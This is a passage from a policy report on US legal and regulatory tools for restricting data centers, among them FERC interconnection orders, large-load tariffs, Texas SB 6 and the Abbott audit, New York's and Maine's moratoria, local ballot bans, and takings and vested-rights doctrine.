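Neither ruling depended on motive, which was so important in the nuclear cases. If legislators raised data center rates because they feared AI, that would still count as setting retail rates under the Federal Power Act. The state might lose a challenge under a federal AI law, but probably not under the Federal Power Act.

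### Who controls the connection

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. He used a 1977 law that lets the secretary propose rules to the commission. According to the law firm White & Case, the department asserted that FERC already had jurisdiction over these connections. The department reasoned that FERC has long regulated how power plants connect to interstate lines, and that a large customer on the same lines is not very different. State regulators objected that connecting a retail customer is part of serving that customer.

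If FERC had accepted the whole claim, states would have lost much of their control over how fast data centers join the grid. On June 18, 2026, it took a narrower position and ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or change them, with 60 days to respond. These operators run the transmission network and the wholesale market across most of the country. The orders did not change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

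The most important of the six orders went to PJM, which serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of them coming from data centers. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive authority over one step, the study of whether the transmission system can serve a new large load and what upgrades it would need. FERC reasoned that the study determines which upgrades get built, and that their cost goes into federal transmission rates.

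The commissioners also wrote that states would continue to regulate where a project may be built, which companies may make retail sales to large loads, and the terms of those sales. They did not decide who has authority over the rest of the process.

Suppose a developer asks a Virginia utility for 300 megawatts. FERC wants the transmission study finished within 60 to 90 days, under published rules that discourage developers from filing the same project in several places. The state commission still sets the rate and contract terms, and the county decides whether the data center can be built. Virginia could make the developer wait for a retail contract, but it could not order PJM to stop studying data centers.

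FERC had divided authority in much the same way in a December 2025 order on data centers that share a site with a power plant. It kept exclusive jurisdiction over connecting the plant to the interstate grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. States kept "exclusive authority" over retail terms and over where power plants are built, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. In the many states that give one utility a monopoly on retail sales, a developer cannot buy electricity directly from the plant next door.

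### FERC sends a problem back to the states

Data centers were arriving faster than new power plants, so PJM proposed to let a data center connect without bringing new supply if the center agreed to lose power first when supplies ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The jurisdictional finding is consistent with *EPSA*, because the conditions under which a retail customer loses power look a lot like terms of a retail sale.

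The decision left the issue "largely in the hands of states", according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The trade publication RTO Insider reported that FERC had also denied a complaint seeking authority for PJM to turn large loads away. So a state can now impose curtailment terms that PJM failed to impose on the whole region.

The power to curtail data centers is of limited use to a single state in PJM, because PJM's members share one pool of generation. The price that PJM pays power plants to be available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day to about $270 in a single year, partly because of expected demand from data centers. New Jersey's customers help pay for the shortage, but New Jersey can't curtail a data center in Virginia. Virginia collects the tax revenue from that data center, so it has less reason than its neighbors to want it curtailed.

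FERC may yet take over more of the interconnection process. Commissioner David LaCerte warned in June that the commission would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, and added, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study new loads and new generators together in a one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible loads, bring-your-own-capacity rules and clearer costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

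FERC also kept the Energy Department's original request open for regions without a grid operator, as White & Case notes. Those regions include much of the Southeast, where state commissions regulate utilities that own both the power plants and the wires.

### The duty to serve

A utility usually has a monopoly in its territory. In return, state law requires it to serve anyone there who applies and pays, at reasonable rates and without undue discrimination. The word "undue" leaves room for justified differences, so a commission can let a utility charge a data center more than a bakery if the data center costs more to serve. It can't normally let a utility charge one AI company more than another for the same service, or refuse a customer because commissioners dislike what the customer's computers do. A legislature can change these duties, and some have added special rules for large loads, but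 a commission can't change the duties on its own.

The duty to serve does not require a utility to provide power it cannot deliver. AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and much of the rest of the state, wanted to sell electricity to data centers, but in March 2023 it stopped accepting new data center requests in central Ohio because its transmission lines there were running out of capacity. The halt lasted more than two years and was probably one of the most effective restrictions on data centers in the country at the time.

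Ohio's regulators ended the halt by approving new terms of service, which have become a common model for other states.

### What a large-load tariff costs

Utilities worry about building lines and power plants for a data center that never arrives, or that closes early. The remaining customers would have to pay for that construction. A large-load tariff moves some of that risk to the data center.

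AEP Ohio's tariff, which the state commission approved in July 2025, applies to new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. Each must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signs up for, even if it uses less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including up to four years for the site to build up to full power. The customer must also show that it can afford the commitment, and it owes an exit fee if it leaves early. Data center companies had objected to being singled out, since a large factory can also leave a utility with unused lines.

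The monthly bill for a customer with a 100-megawatt contract shows how the minimum works. Suppose the utility charges $10 a month for each kilowatt of demand, and the energy itself costs $60 per megawatt-hour. Both prices are round numbers for illustration. In a 30-day month with steady use, the customer would pay:

| Power used | Demand billed | Demand charge | Energy | Total | Total without the minimum |
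|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100 MW | $1.00 million | $4.32 million | $5.32 million | $5.32 million |
| 50 MW | 85 MW | $0.85 million | $2.16 million | $3.01 million | $2.66 million |
| 0 MW | 85 MW | $0.85 million | $0 | $0.85 million | $0 |

The minimum payment adds nothing to the bill of a data center that runs at full power, but adds 13% at half power. A data center that never opens still owes $850,000 a month, or $81.6 million over eight years at that level. If the contract had also risen through steps of 20, 40, 60 and 80 megawatts in the four years before that, the minimum payments for those years would add $20.4 million, for a total of $102 million.

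The minimum of $102 million over 12 years is a small risk for a frontier AI developer. Building and equipping a 100-megawatt AI data center costs roughly $4 billion or more, most of it for chips, so the minimum is about 2.5% of the investment. But it is prohibitive for a speculator who has an option on farmland and hopes to resell the site with a power connection.

This probably explains why AEP Ohio's queue shrank after the tariff. Developers had asked the utility about connecting more than 30 gigawatts of data centers before it, and about 13 gigawatts remained afterward. Developers often apply in several places for one project, and many of the lost requests had no tenant or financing, so the 17-gigawatt drop overstates how much data center capacity Ohio prevented. Removing those requests may even have helped the serious projects by shortening the queue.

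Regulators in other states have adopted similar terms. In Virginia, where Dominion Energy supplies power as well as delivering it, the commission approved 14-year contracts for customers of 25 megawatts or more, starting in 2027. These customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, and at least 60% of the generation capacity. The generation charge matters because new power plants cost far more than new lines. In 2025, Oregon's legislature ordered its commission to put data centers above 20 megawatts in their own rate class, to keep their costs off household bills.

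A commission could not easily turn such a tariff into a tax on AI. At the prices above, a 100-megawatt site running all year would pay about $65 million for electricity. If its equipment cost $4 billion and lasted five years, that would add $800 million a year. Raising the power bill by a quarter would therefore increase the site's annual cost by about 2%. To change a developer's plans through price alone, a state would probably have to raise the rate to several times its current level, but a commission has to be able to tie rates to the cost of service.

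### Curtailment and Texas SB 6

Texas passed the best-known curtailment law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It applies mainly to customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more, a threshold that the state's Public Utility Commission may lower. Large customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. When a power shortage is imminent, the grid operator can also tell some sites to switch to their backup generators.

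The law also requires developers to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study of a connection, show that they control the site, and disclose whether they are seeking power for a similar project elsewhere in Texas. A data center that wants to take power directly from an existing plant needs state approval, because the plant would then have less to sell to other customers.

A curtailment duty has little effect on what an AI developer can build. The Texas emergency blackouts of February 2021, the worst in the state's history, lasted about 70 hours. A data center without power that whole time would have lost less than 1% of its operating time that year. Developers save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, so they can resume from the last copy after an interruption. An outage is more disruptive for a site that answers users' requests, but the developer can often send those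 requests to another data center.

A data center that accepts curtailment can be connected sooner. If it agrees to use less power during the few hours when the grid is full, the utility may not need to build new lines first. In June, FERC asked grid operators to consider services for such flexible loads.

### Bring your own power

Some regulators want data centers to pay for enough new generation to match the power they will use. In January 2026 the governors of all 13 PJM states met White House officials and endorsed a version of this idea. Under their statement of principles, PJM would buy new generating capacity and charge the cost to the electricity suppliers of data centers that had neither obtained their own capacity nor agreed to have their power curtailed.

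PJM's attempt to carry this out shows how uncertain forecasts of large loads are. In September FERC approved only part of the purchase plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs, and PJM postponed the auction, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. Utilities then lowered their forecasts. Jefferies analysts estimated that PJM might therefore buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A state that had required developers to build power plants based on the earlier forecasts might have ended up with far too many.

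States have a better claim than PJM to impose such a rule, since they regulate retail service and the choice of power plants. After *Hughes*, a state could probably require a data center to contract for new supply before a utility serves it. The state could not guarantee the new plant a price that depended on selling into the wholesale auction. A rule between those two would be open to challenge, because almost every new plant in the PJM region sells into that auction.

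The requirement can delay a project by years, because large gas turbines have long waiting lists and a new nuclear plant takes much longer. The requirement also gives a developer more experience supplying its own electricity, which could later help it avoid the public grid.

### The Texas pause

Texas went further in August 2026. Developers had asked to connect as much as 474 gigawatts of projects to the state's main grid, more than five times its record demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, did not expect most of them to be built soon. It had planned to study projects in groups, starting with Batch Zero. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that up to 200 gigawatts might have qualified for that first group, and that officials thought 65 gigawatts most likely to be built by 2032.

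ERCOT was due to tell developers on August 7 whether they had qualified. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission, whose members he appoints, to audit data centers seeking a connection and to approve no more until the audit was finished (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT delayed Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

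Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development a year earlier. By August he led his reelection race by one percentage point in a Fox News poll, and many rural voters were angry about data centers and the power lines that would serve them. His Democratic opponent, state Rep. Gina Hinojosa, said the pause could last only a day and called for a moratorium until the legislature next met. Nobody involved presented the pause as a response to the risks of AI models.

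The audit went well beyond electricity. Developers had to disclose their finances, who owned each project, how it would cool its computers, how much water it would use, which tax breaks it received and how it would affect the community, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). Abbott wrote that any project that did not comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

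Texas used the power connection to demand information that a utility would not need to plan a line, which is a useful precedent for a state that wants to learn more about data centers. But every item on the list concerned the project's backers or its local effects, not the AI models that would run there.

*More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reported that within a week, a growing group of developers, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to the governor's standards. They had good reason to, because disclosure is a small burden compared with losing a place in the queue. Industry support also made some observers suspicious. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported that some policy watchers doubted the audit would do much to slow growth.

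The pause covered much less than the 474 gigawatts suggest. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that state officials planned to audit up to 300 projects, most of them data centers, and that ERCOT had already intended to audit several proposals before Abbott acted. *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) reports that about 300 large data centers faced possible delays and that many other projects fell outside the directive.

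The directive covered only new connections to ERCOT, so it did not affect data centers already running, projects in El Paso and other areas at the edges of the state that belong to neighboring grids, or sites that never connect to a grid. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the pause "another Band-Aid" because so many data centers were already operating or on their way.

BNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centers and cost the projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $30 million per 100 megawatts, less than 1% of the cost of building and equipping a site of that size. The delay may matter more to an AI developer racing its competitors.

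In August, ERCOT said it planned to finish the Texas governor's data center audit by December (Weber 2026, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*). Officials warned that the pause could also affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

By mid-September ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers, a larger group than the projects under audit (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It released its questions on September 18 and was checking whether the large projects were ready to build (Weber 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*). No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. If ERCOT restarted the process as soon as it finished, Batch Zero would have lost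 about four months.

### Why Texas has more room

No other governor in the continental United States could have done quite the same thing. The ERCOT grid lies entirely within Texas and exchanges only small amounts of power with its neighbors, through links that do not bring it under FERC's general jurisdiction. FERC acknowledged in its June order to PJM that wholesale sales within ERCOT are not in interstate commerce, and it sent no order to ERCOT. The same state officials therefore oversee the wholesale market, the transmission lines and the process for connecting customers.

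Texas utilities have worked hard to preserve this arrangement. In May 1976 one company secretly sent power into Oklahoma for a few hours, hoping to bring the Texas grid under federal jurisdiction. Other Texas utilities then cut their connections to it. The legal fight lasted years and ended with the special links.

In PJM, a governor who wanted to pause connections would have to act through the state's utilities and its commission. The state could delay retail contracts, but the transmission studies would continue under federal rules. A utility facing both a state pause and a federal study deadline would probably ask FERC or a court which one to follow. FERC said in June that it did not intend to intrude on state authority over retail service, which would help the state.

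Texas's advantage comes from geography and the wording of the Federal Power Act. That advantage does not protect the state from an AI preemption law, and Congress could very likely extend FERC's authority over ERCOT, where FERC already oversees reliability standards.

### Which tools can stop a project

The tools differ a lot in what they do to a developer that has money and wants to build:

| State action | Cost | Timing | Can it stop a project? |
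|---|---|---|---|
| Large-load tariff | Modest increase | Little delay, and sometimes a shorter queue | Mostly speculative ones |
| Curtailment duty | Small increase | Hours or days of lost use | No |
| Bring-your-own-power rule | Large increase | Often years | Sometimes, if no supply is available |
| Pause on connections | Cost of waiting | Months or longer | Only if it lasts |
| Refusal to approve a power plant or line | Cost of finding other supply | Often years | Yes, if the site has no other source |

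The power to approve or reject new power plants and lines is the closest thing a commission has to a veto over a data center. It is also the commission's least visible power, because the decision is formally about the plant or line. In August 2025, Louisiana's commission approved three gas plants, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, so that the utility Entergy could serve a huge Meta data center. If the commissioners had refused, Entergy would have had no obvious way to power the site at that scale. The approval left other customers with some of the risk, because Meta's contract lasts 15 years and gas plants usually run for 30 or more.

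Texas politicians have seen the same opportunity in transmission. Days before the pause, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and state Sen. Charles Schwertner, both Republicans, urged the commission to reject applications for $33 billion worth of new high-voltage lines, as Webb reported. The lines would also supply the oil and gas industry, so rejecting them would hurt customers Texas wants to keep. Commissions usually face a similar problem, because plants and lines serve a whole region and a commission cannot withhold them from data centers alone.

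## How far can zoning and construction bans go?

A county can refuse a data center without cutting off power to anyone else, which is hard for a utility commission to do. It can also make the refusal permanent. The U.S. Constitution gives developers few strong arguments against a local ban, and most existing bans would probably survive in federal court. State law is the bigger obstacle. It determines whether a town may pause construction, it protects developers who already have permits, and a legislature can take the decision away from the town.

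### Where localities get the power

Zoning divides a town into districts and lists what owners may build in each. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926). Euclid, a Cleveland suburb, had zoned part of a company's land for houses. The company said the land was worth $10,000 an acre for industry and at most $2,500 for houses. The Court accepted that loss because the ordinance was not "clearly arbitrary and unreasonable", and federal judges have mostly deferred to zoning decisions since.

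Towns and counties do most of the zoning, but the police power they use to do it belongs to the state. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the US Supreme Court held that a state may expand, reduce or withdraw its cities' powers as it likes. Legislatures delegate zoning power to localities through enabling acts, and some state constitutions also give cities some self-government, known as home rule.

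A town's powers therefore depend on its state. In the 1970s Fairfax County, Virginia, stopped accepting development plans while it rewrote its zoning, and the state supreme court ruled in 1975 that the county had no authority to do so. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled similarly in 2001. Pennsylvania towns must also leave room for every lawful use of land, so they can restrict data centers but can't easily ban them. A Minnesota statute, by contrast, lets cities halt development for a year while they study it.

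The enabling acts also limit the reasons for which a locality can zone. They authorize zoning for the health, safety and welfare of the community, and courts generally expect it to address land use and effects on neighbors. If a town banned data centers because an AI model might help someone build a biological weapon, a developer could argue that the legislature never authorized the town to zone for that purpose. The legislature would not face the same objection because it holds the state's full police power.

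The mildest local tool is a change to the zoning code. Many codes never mentioned data centers, so officials treated them as offices or warehouses. A developer could often build one "by right", meaning staff had to approve any plan that met the written standards. A county can instead make data centers a conditional use, which officials may refuse after a public hearing.

Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than any other US county, ended by-right approval for them in March 2025. New proposals now generally need a vote of the county's elected supervisors, who can reject them one at a time. The county did not impose a moratorium, which a Virginia county would have trouble defending after the Fairfax ruling.

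### New York's order and Maine's veto

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause permitting for large data centers statewide, three weeks before Texas paused grid connections. In Executive Order 62, Governor Kathy Hochul told the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing applications for data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air, noise levels and disadvantaged communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

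The order relies on the governor's control of state agencies and on the State Environmental Quality Review Act, an existing statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they approve a project. Agencies now cannot carry out that review for individual projects until the study of the whole industry is done, as Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* explains.

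Applications that the department had declared complete before July 14 can go ahead. State law sets deadlines for deciding complete applications, so this exemption probably makes the order easier to defend. A developer could still argue that the governor has suspended a permit system that only the legislature has the power to change, and that argument would be stronger if the study took a long time.

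The order has other gaps. It covers only discretionary permits, which officials may refuse, so it doesn't block a project that needs only routine registrations from the department, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Local governments can also keep issuing their own approvals. The law firm suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay under 50 megawatts. Splitting a campus into neighboring buildings would not get a project under that limit, because the order counts facilities on adjoining sites together.

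Sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are also exempt. The education exemption names Empire AI, a consortium that runs AI computers for New York universities, so a university could train AI models at a site where the order would bar a company from running a video streaming service. An AI company could argue that training a frontier model is research, but the order's examples of research are quantum computing and biomedicine, which suggests that the drafters meant other kinds of work.

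Hochul acted while a stricter bill from the legislature awaited her decision. The Assembly had passed that bill 102 to 39 and the Senate by more than two to one (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). Her office said the bill was complex and needed more work. On December 2 it had still not reached her, and supporters were rallying for it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

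Maine had nearly acted first. In April 2026 its legislature voted for a pause of about 18 months, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, according to the Sun Journal. The table compares the three measures.

| | New York order | New York bill | Maine bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 50 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals it stops | Discretionary permits from the state environmental agency | All new approvals from that agency | State and municipal permits |
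| Length | Until the study ends, roughly a year | One year | Until November 1, 2027 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor | Dead after the governor's veto |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would exempt projects already under construction from its one-year pause on permits. It would also put large data centers in their own rate classes for electricity and water, so that other customers would not pay for them. The state would have 18 months to finish the study meant to guide what comes next, so when the pause ended, lawmakers would have to extend it or let permits resume without the study.

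Maine's bill was broader because it also stopped towns from issuing permits, and that led to its defeat. The town of Jay lost a paper mill in 2023, and with it about 22% of its tax base. It had spent two years working on a $550 million data center for the site. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, and the legislature failed to override her. She supported a moratorium and would have signed the bill with an exemption for Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Mills did sign a separate bill that bars data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

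Lawmakers in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers by July, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). The Rockefeller Institute compared the bills' thresholds, which ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in states such as Oklahoma and Minnesota. The difference hardly matters for frontier AI, since the largest training sites need hundreds of megawatts. A low threshold mostly affects ordinary cloud and business computing.

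New York's pause also hinders AI developers less than it might seem to. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the state has not attracted the largest data centers. Developers had requested almost 12 gigawatts of grid connections there, but connection queues include many projects that nobody will build.

### Local bans and the November votes

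Most of the restrictions now in force are local. Larimer County, Colorado, has a temporary moratorium, for example, and a Maryland county adopted a two-year one in July 2026. Voters have gone further than many of their officials. Ballotpedia counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers on November 3, and in 40 of them voters favored limits. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, measures, sorted the results by type:

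| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, required votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a nonbinding statement against data centers | 2 |
| Rejected a rezoning or another step toward a project | 6 |
| Rejected a nonbinding statement of support | 7 |

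The legal change was smaller than the total suggests. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory, and four were votes on separate parcels in Wilmington, Ohio. Half of the 40 created a ban or a moratorium. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

Ohio had 21 of the measures, partly because its constitution lets city residents put charter amendments on the ballot. Four Ohio cities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers above 25 megawatts, and others, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

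Grove City, another Ohio city, will now hold a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The Supreme Court approved this kind of rule in *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), after Eastlake, Ohio, required 55% of voters to ratify every zoning change. A developer argued that voters, unlike a zoning board, do not have to follow any standards. The Court answered that the people may keep a legislative power for themselves, although a landowner can still challenge an arbitrary result.

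### The official reasons

Neither New York nor Maine cited the safety of AI models as a reason for its statewide measures. Hochul's order cites water supplies, the growth of electricity demand, the risk that utilities build for customers who never arrive, and effects on neighbors such as noise and light, according to ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62*. The New York bill requires a study of much the same subjects, plus electronic waste, farmland and public subsidies. In Maine, the bill's sponsor cited "ratepayers, our electric grid and our environment" in a statement from the Maine House Democrats.

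Mills came closest to addressing AI itself when she wrote in her veto letter that Maine should plan for large data centers "as the use of artificial intelligence becomes more widespread". But she was describing AI as a source of demand for electricity and land, not as a danger.

Local campaigns had similar concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Some voters may also have been thinking about job losses or dangerous AI, but they did not have to give their reasons. This could matter if a federal AI law made a state's motive relevant. In the Vermont Yankee case, judges could read what legislators had said in committee. Secret ballots leave no such record, although campaign materials and the measure's text may provide some evidence of motive.

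Because these measures don't mention AI, they would be easier to defend under a preemption law, but this also limits what they can achieve for AI safety. A developer can answer every objection on New York's list by paying for its own power lines, using little water and building far from houses, without anyone examining the model it plans to train.

### Is a moratorium a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when government takes private property, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a law that removes all economically beneficial use of land is normally a taking, whatever the government's reasons.

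Landowners around Lake Tahoe tried to apply that rule to a temporary building ban. A regional agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it worked out how to keep runoff from clouding the lake. The landowners, many of whom had bought their lots to build a house, argued that they had lost every use of their land during the ban, so the agency automatically owed them compensation.

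In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against landowners who sought compensation for a 32-month building moratorium. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a court can't consider those 32 months separately from the rest of an owner's property interest. He reasoned that land can still be used after a moratorium and recovers its value when the moratorium ends. He also worried that automatic compensation would make officials rush their planning or abandon it.

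Under the ruling, governments may still have to compensate owners for some pauses. Courts apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. Stevens added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". Nashville's pause is only six months. New York's could last more than a year if the state's study runs late, and Maine's, as written, would have done so.

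An AI developer would say that a year's delay hurts it much more than it hurt a family at Lake Tahoe. AI companies race each other month by month, whereas the trial judge in the Tahoe case noted that people there waited an average of 25 years between buying a lot and building on it. But takings law is mainly about the value of property, and a developer that can't build a data center can usually put up a warehouse or sell the land. Even a permanent ban would rarely leave the land with no use, and the company in *Euclid* got no compensation for a claimed 75% loss in its land's value.

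### Due process and equal protection

Developers have also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states and localities from taking property without due process or denying anyone equal protection. For ordinary business regulation, courts ask only whether a rule has some rational connection to a legitimate purpose. A town can meet that test by pointing to noise or electricity use, and it normally doesn't have to prove that these were its real reasons. This test is much easier for a town to meet than the one in the nuclear cases.

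Governments do sometimes lose under this test. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a Texas city that required a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities but not for a nursing home or a fraternity house. The city had no believable reason except its residents' hostility. In an April 2026 notice to clients, described in Heatmap's *Data Center Moratoria Are 'Unconstitutional,' Lawsuits Claim* (2026), lawyers at the firm Vorys thought similar claims would be strongest where a government had singled out data centers without sound facts or had acted mainly under political pressure. That is a fair reading of the law, but a data center uses far more electricity than a warehouse, so a town has a factual basis for treating it differently.

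A due process claim also requires the developer to have a property right that the government could take away, and the hope of getting a permit usually isn't one.

DC Blox wanted to build a data center next to the Nashville Zoo. After Nashville adopted a six-month pause on data center permits, the company sued in federal court in August, calling the pause a "targeted attack" on it. The judge dismissed the suit in October, partly because DC Blox had been inconsistent about what property interest it was asserting, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*, reported that the judge gave the company 21 days to restate some of its claims but refused to suspend the pause.

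Nashville had written new data center rules by the time the pause ended on December 1. Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) reported that another federal hearing was due that week. *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (Montesinos, 2026) reported that the city's zoning appeals board decided on December 3 that the project could not go ahead under the old rules. Six months is a trivial delay by itself, but it gave the city time to change the law before the developer had secured its permits.

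Heatmap reported that two similar suits were pending in August. In Michigan, the developer Wixom Industrial One asked a federal court to strike down the city of Wixom's moratorium as an illegal use of the police power. In Ohio, the real estate firm Thor Equities, represented by the Vorys lawyers, sued Urbana for rejecting its project. Urbana's voters have since approved the outright ban, which will make it harder for the city to settle by allowing the project.

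A developer can get a ban lifted without winning in court. In May 2026, Hill County became the first county in Texas to adopt a countywide moratorium, blocking an $80 million project. The developer sued within weeks, and by mid-July the county had dropped the ban. Hill County had a weak case because Texas counties have almost no zoning power. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School's Sabin Center told Heatmap that such suits are fairly cheap for developers and costly for local governments to defend. A county that loses a federal civil rights claim may also have to pay the developer's legal fees.

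### Projects that already have permits

A developer's best claim is often vested rights, a doctrine that stops a government from applying a new zoning rule to a project that has gone far enough under the old one. Many states protect a developer only once it has a valid permit and has spent substantial sums in good faith. Others protect it earlier, sometimes from the day it files an application that meets the rules then in force.

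A lawsuit over a planned data center in Trenton, Ohio, will test how far the doctrine protects a project from a ban passed by voters. The city rezoned an industrial district for data centers in 2025 and gave the real estate company Prologis a zoning certificate that December. The data center would draw 250 megawatts, and press reports link it to Amazon Web Services. In November 2026, about 80% of voters approved a charter amendment that bans data centers above 25 megawatts. Prologis sued nine days later (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

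Prologis says that it has spent more than $42 million and that the city kept issuing permits while a resident's appeal against the project was pending. The company's case looks strong because it has approvals and has begun construction. Ohio courts have also long held that a later zoning change can't defeat an application that complied when the owner filed it. Lawyers for residents have asked Trenton to revoke the certificate. The city says it will defend the lawsuit, although its own officials approved the project that the limit would stop.

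Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided such a fight by following the old rules. It adopted stricter zoning in October 2026, but on November 12 its planning commission unanimously approved a data center whose developers had applied before the change. The chairman said the commission had to judge the application under the previous ordinance.

Vested rights make timing very important for any attempt to slow AI by restricting construction. Nashville acted before DC Blox had its permits, while Trenton's voters acted after Prologis had started building. The doctrine also gives developers a reason to file for permits early whenever a ban seems likely, so a long public debate about a moratorium can increase the number of projects that escape it.

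### States can overrule their localities

A state legislature that wants data centers can take back the zoning power it gave local governments. West Virginia has barred counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Lawmakers there cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. Other states have made smaller changes, such as requiring towns to decide faster or narrowing the grounds for refusing a permit. Thirty-eight states offer data centers tax incentives, so many legislatures have a stake in getting them built.

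State legislatures can quickly override local votes, as Texas did with fracking. Residents of Denton voted to ban it in November 2014. The next spring, the legislature passed a law that left cities almost no control over drilling below the surface, and Denton repealed its ban that June.

The wording of a state's override of local rules matters as much as the wording of a federal preemption clause. A New York law displaced local rules "relating to the regulation" of the oil and gas industry, but two towns used zoning to ban drilling, and the state's highest court upheld the bans in 2014. The court reasoned that a rule about where an industry may operate does not regulate how it operates, which is close to Justice Blackmun's view of reactor bans. West Virginia's wording leaves towns much less room for that argument.

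A state can also overrule a town that wants a data center, as Maine's bill would have done to Jay. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, opposed a statewide moratorium in New York because he wanted local governments to be free to make their own deals with technology companies. New York's order leaves local permits alone, but a town's approval isn't enough for a project that also needs a discretionary permit from the state.

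### How much have local fights stopped?

Local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center development in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review. The best-known counts of this kind come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs that gathers cases from public sources. Its first report, in 2025, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, for a total of $64 billion.

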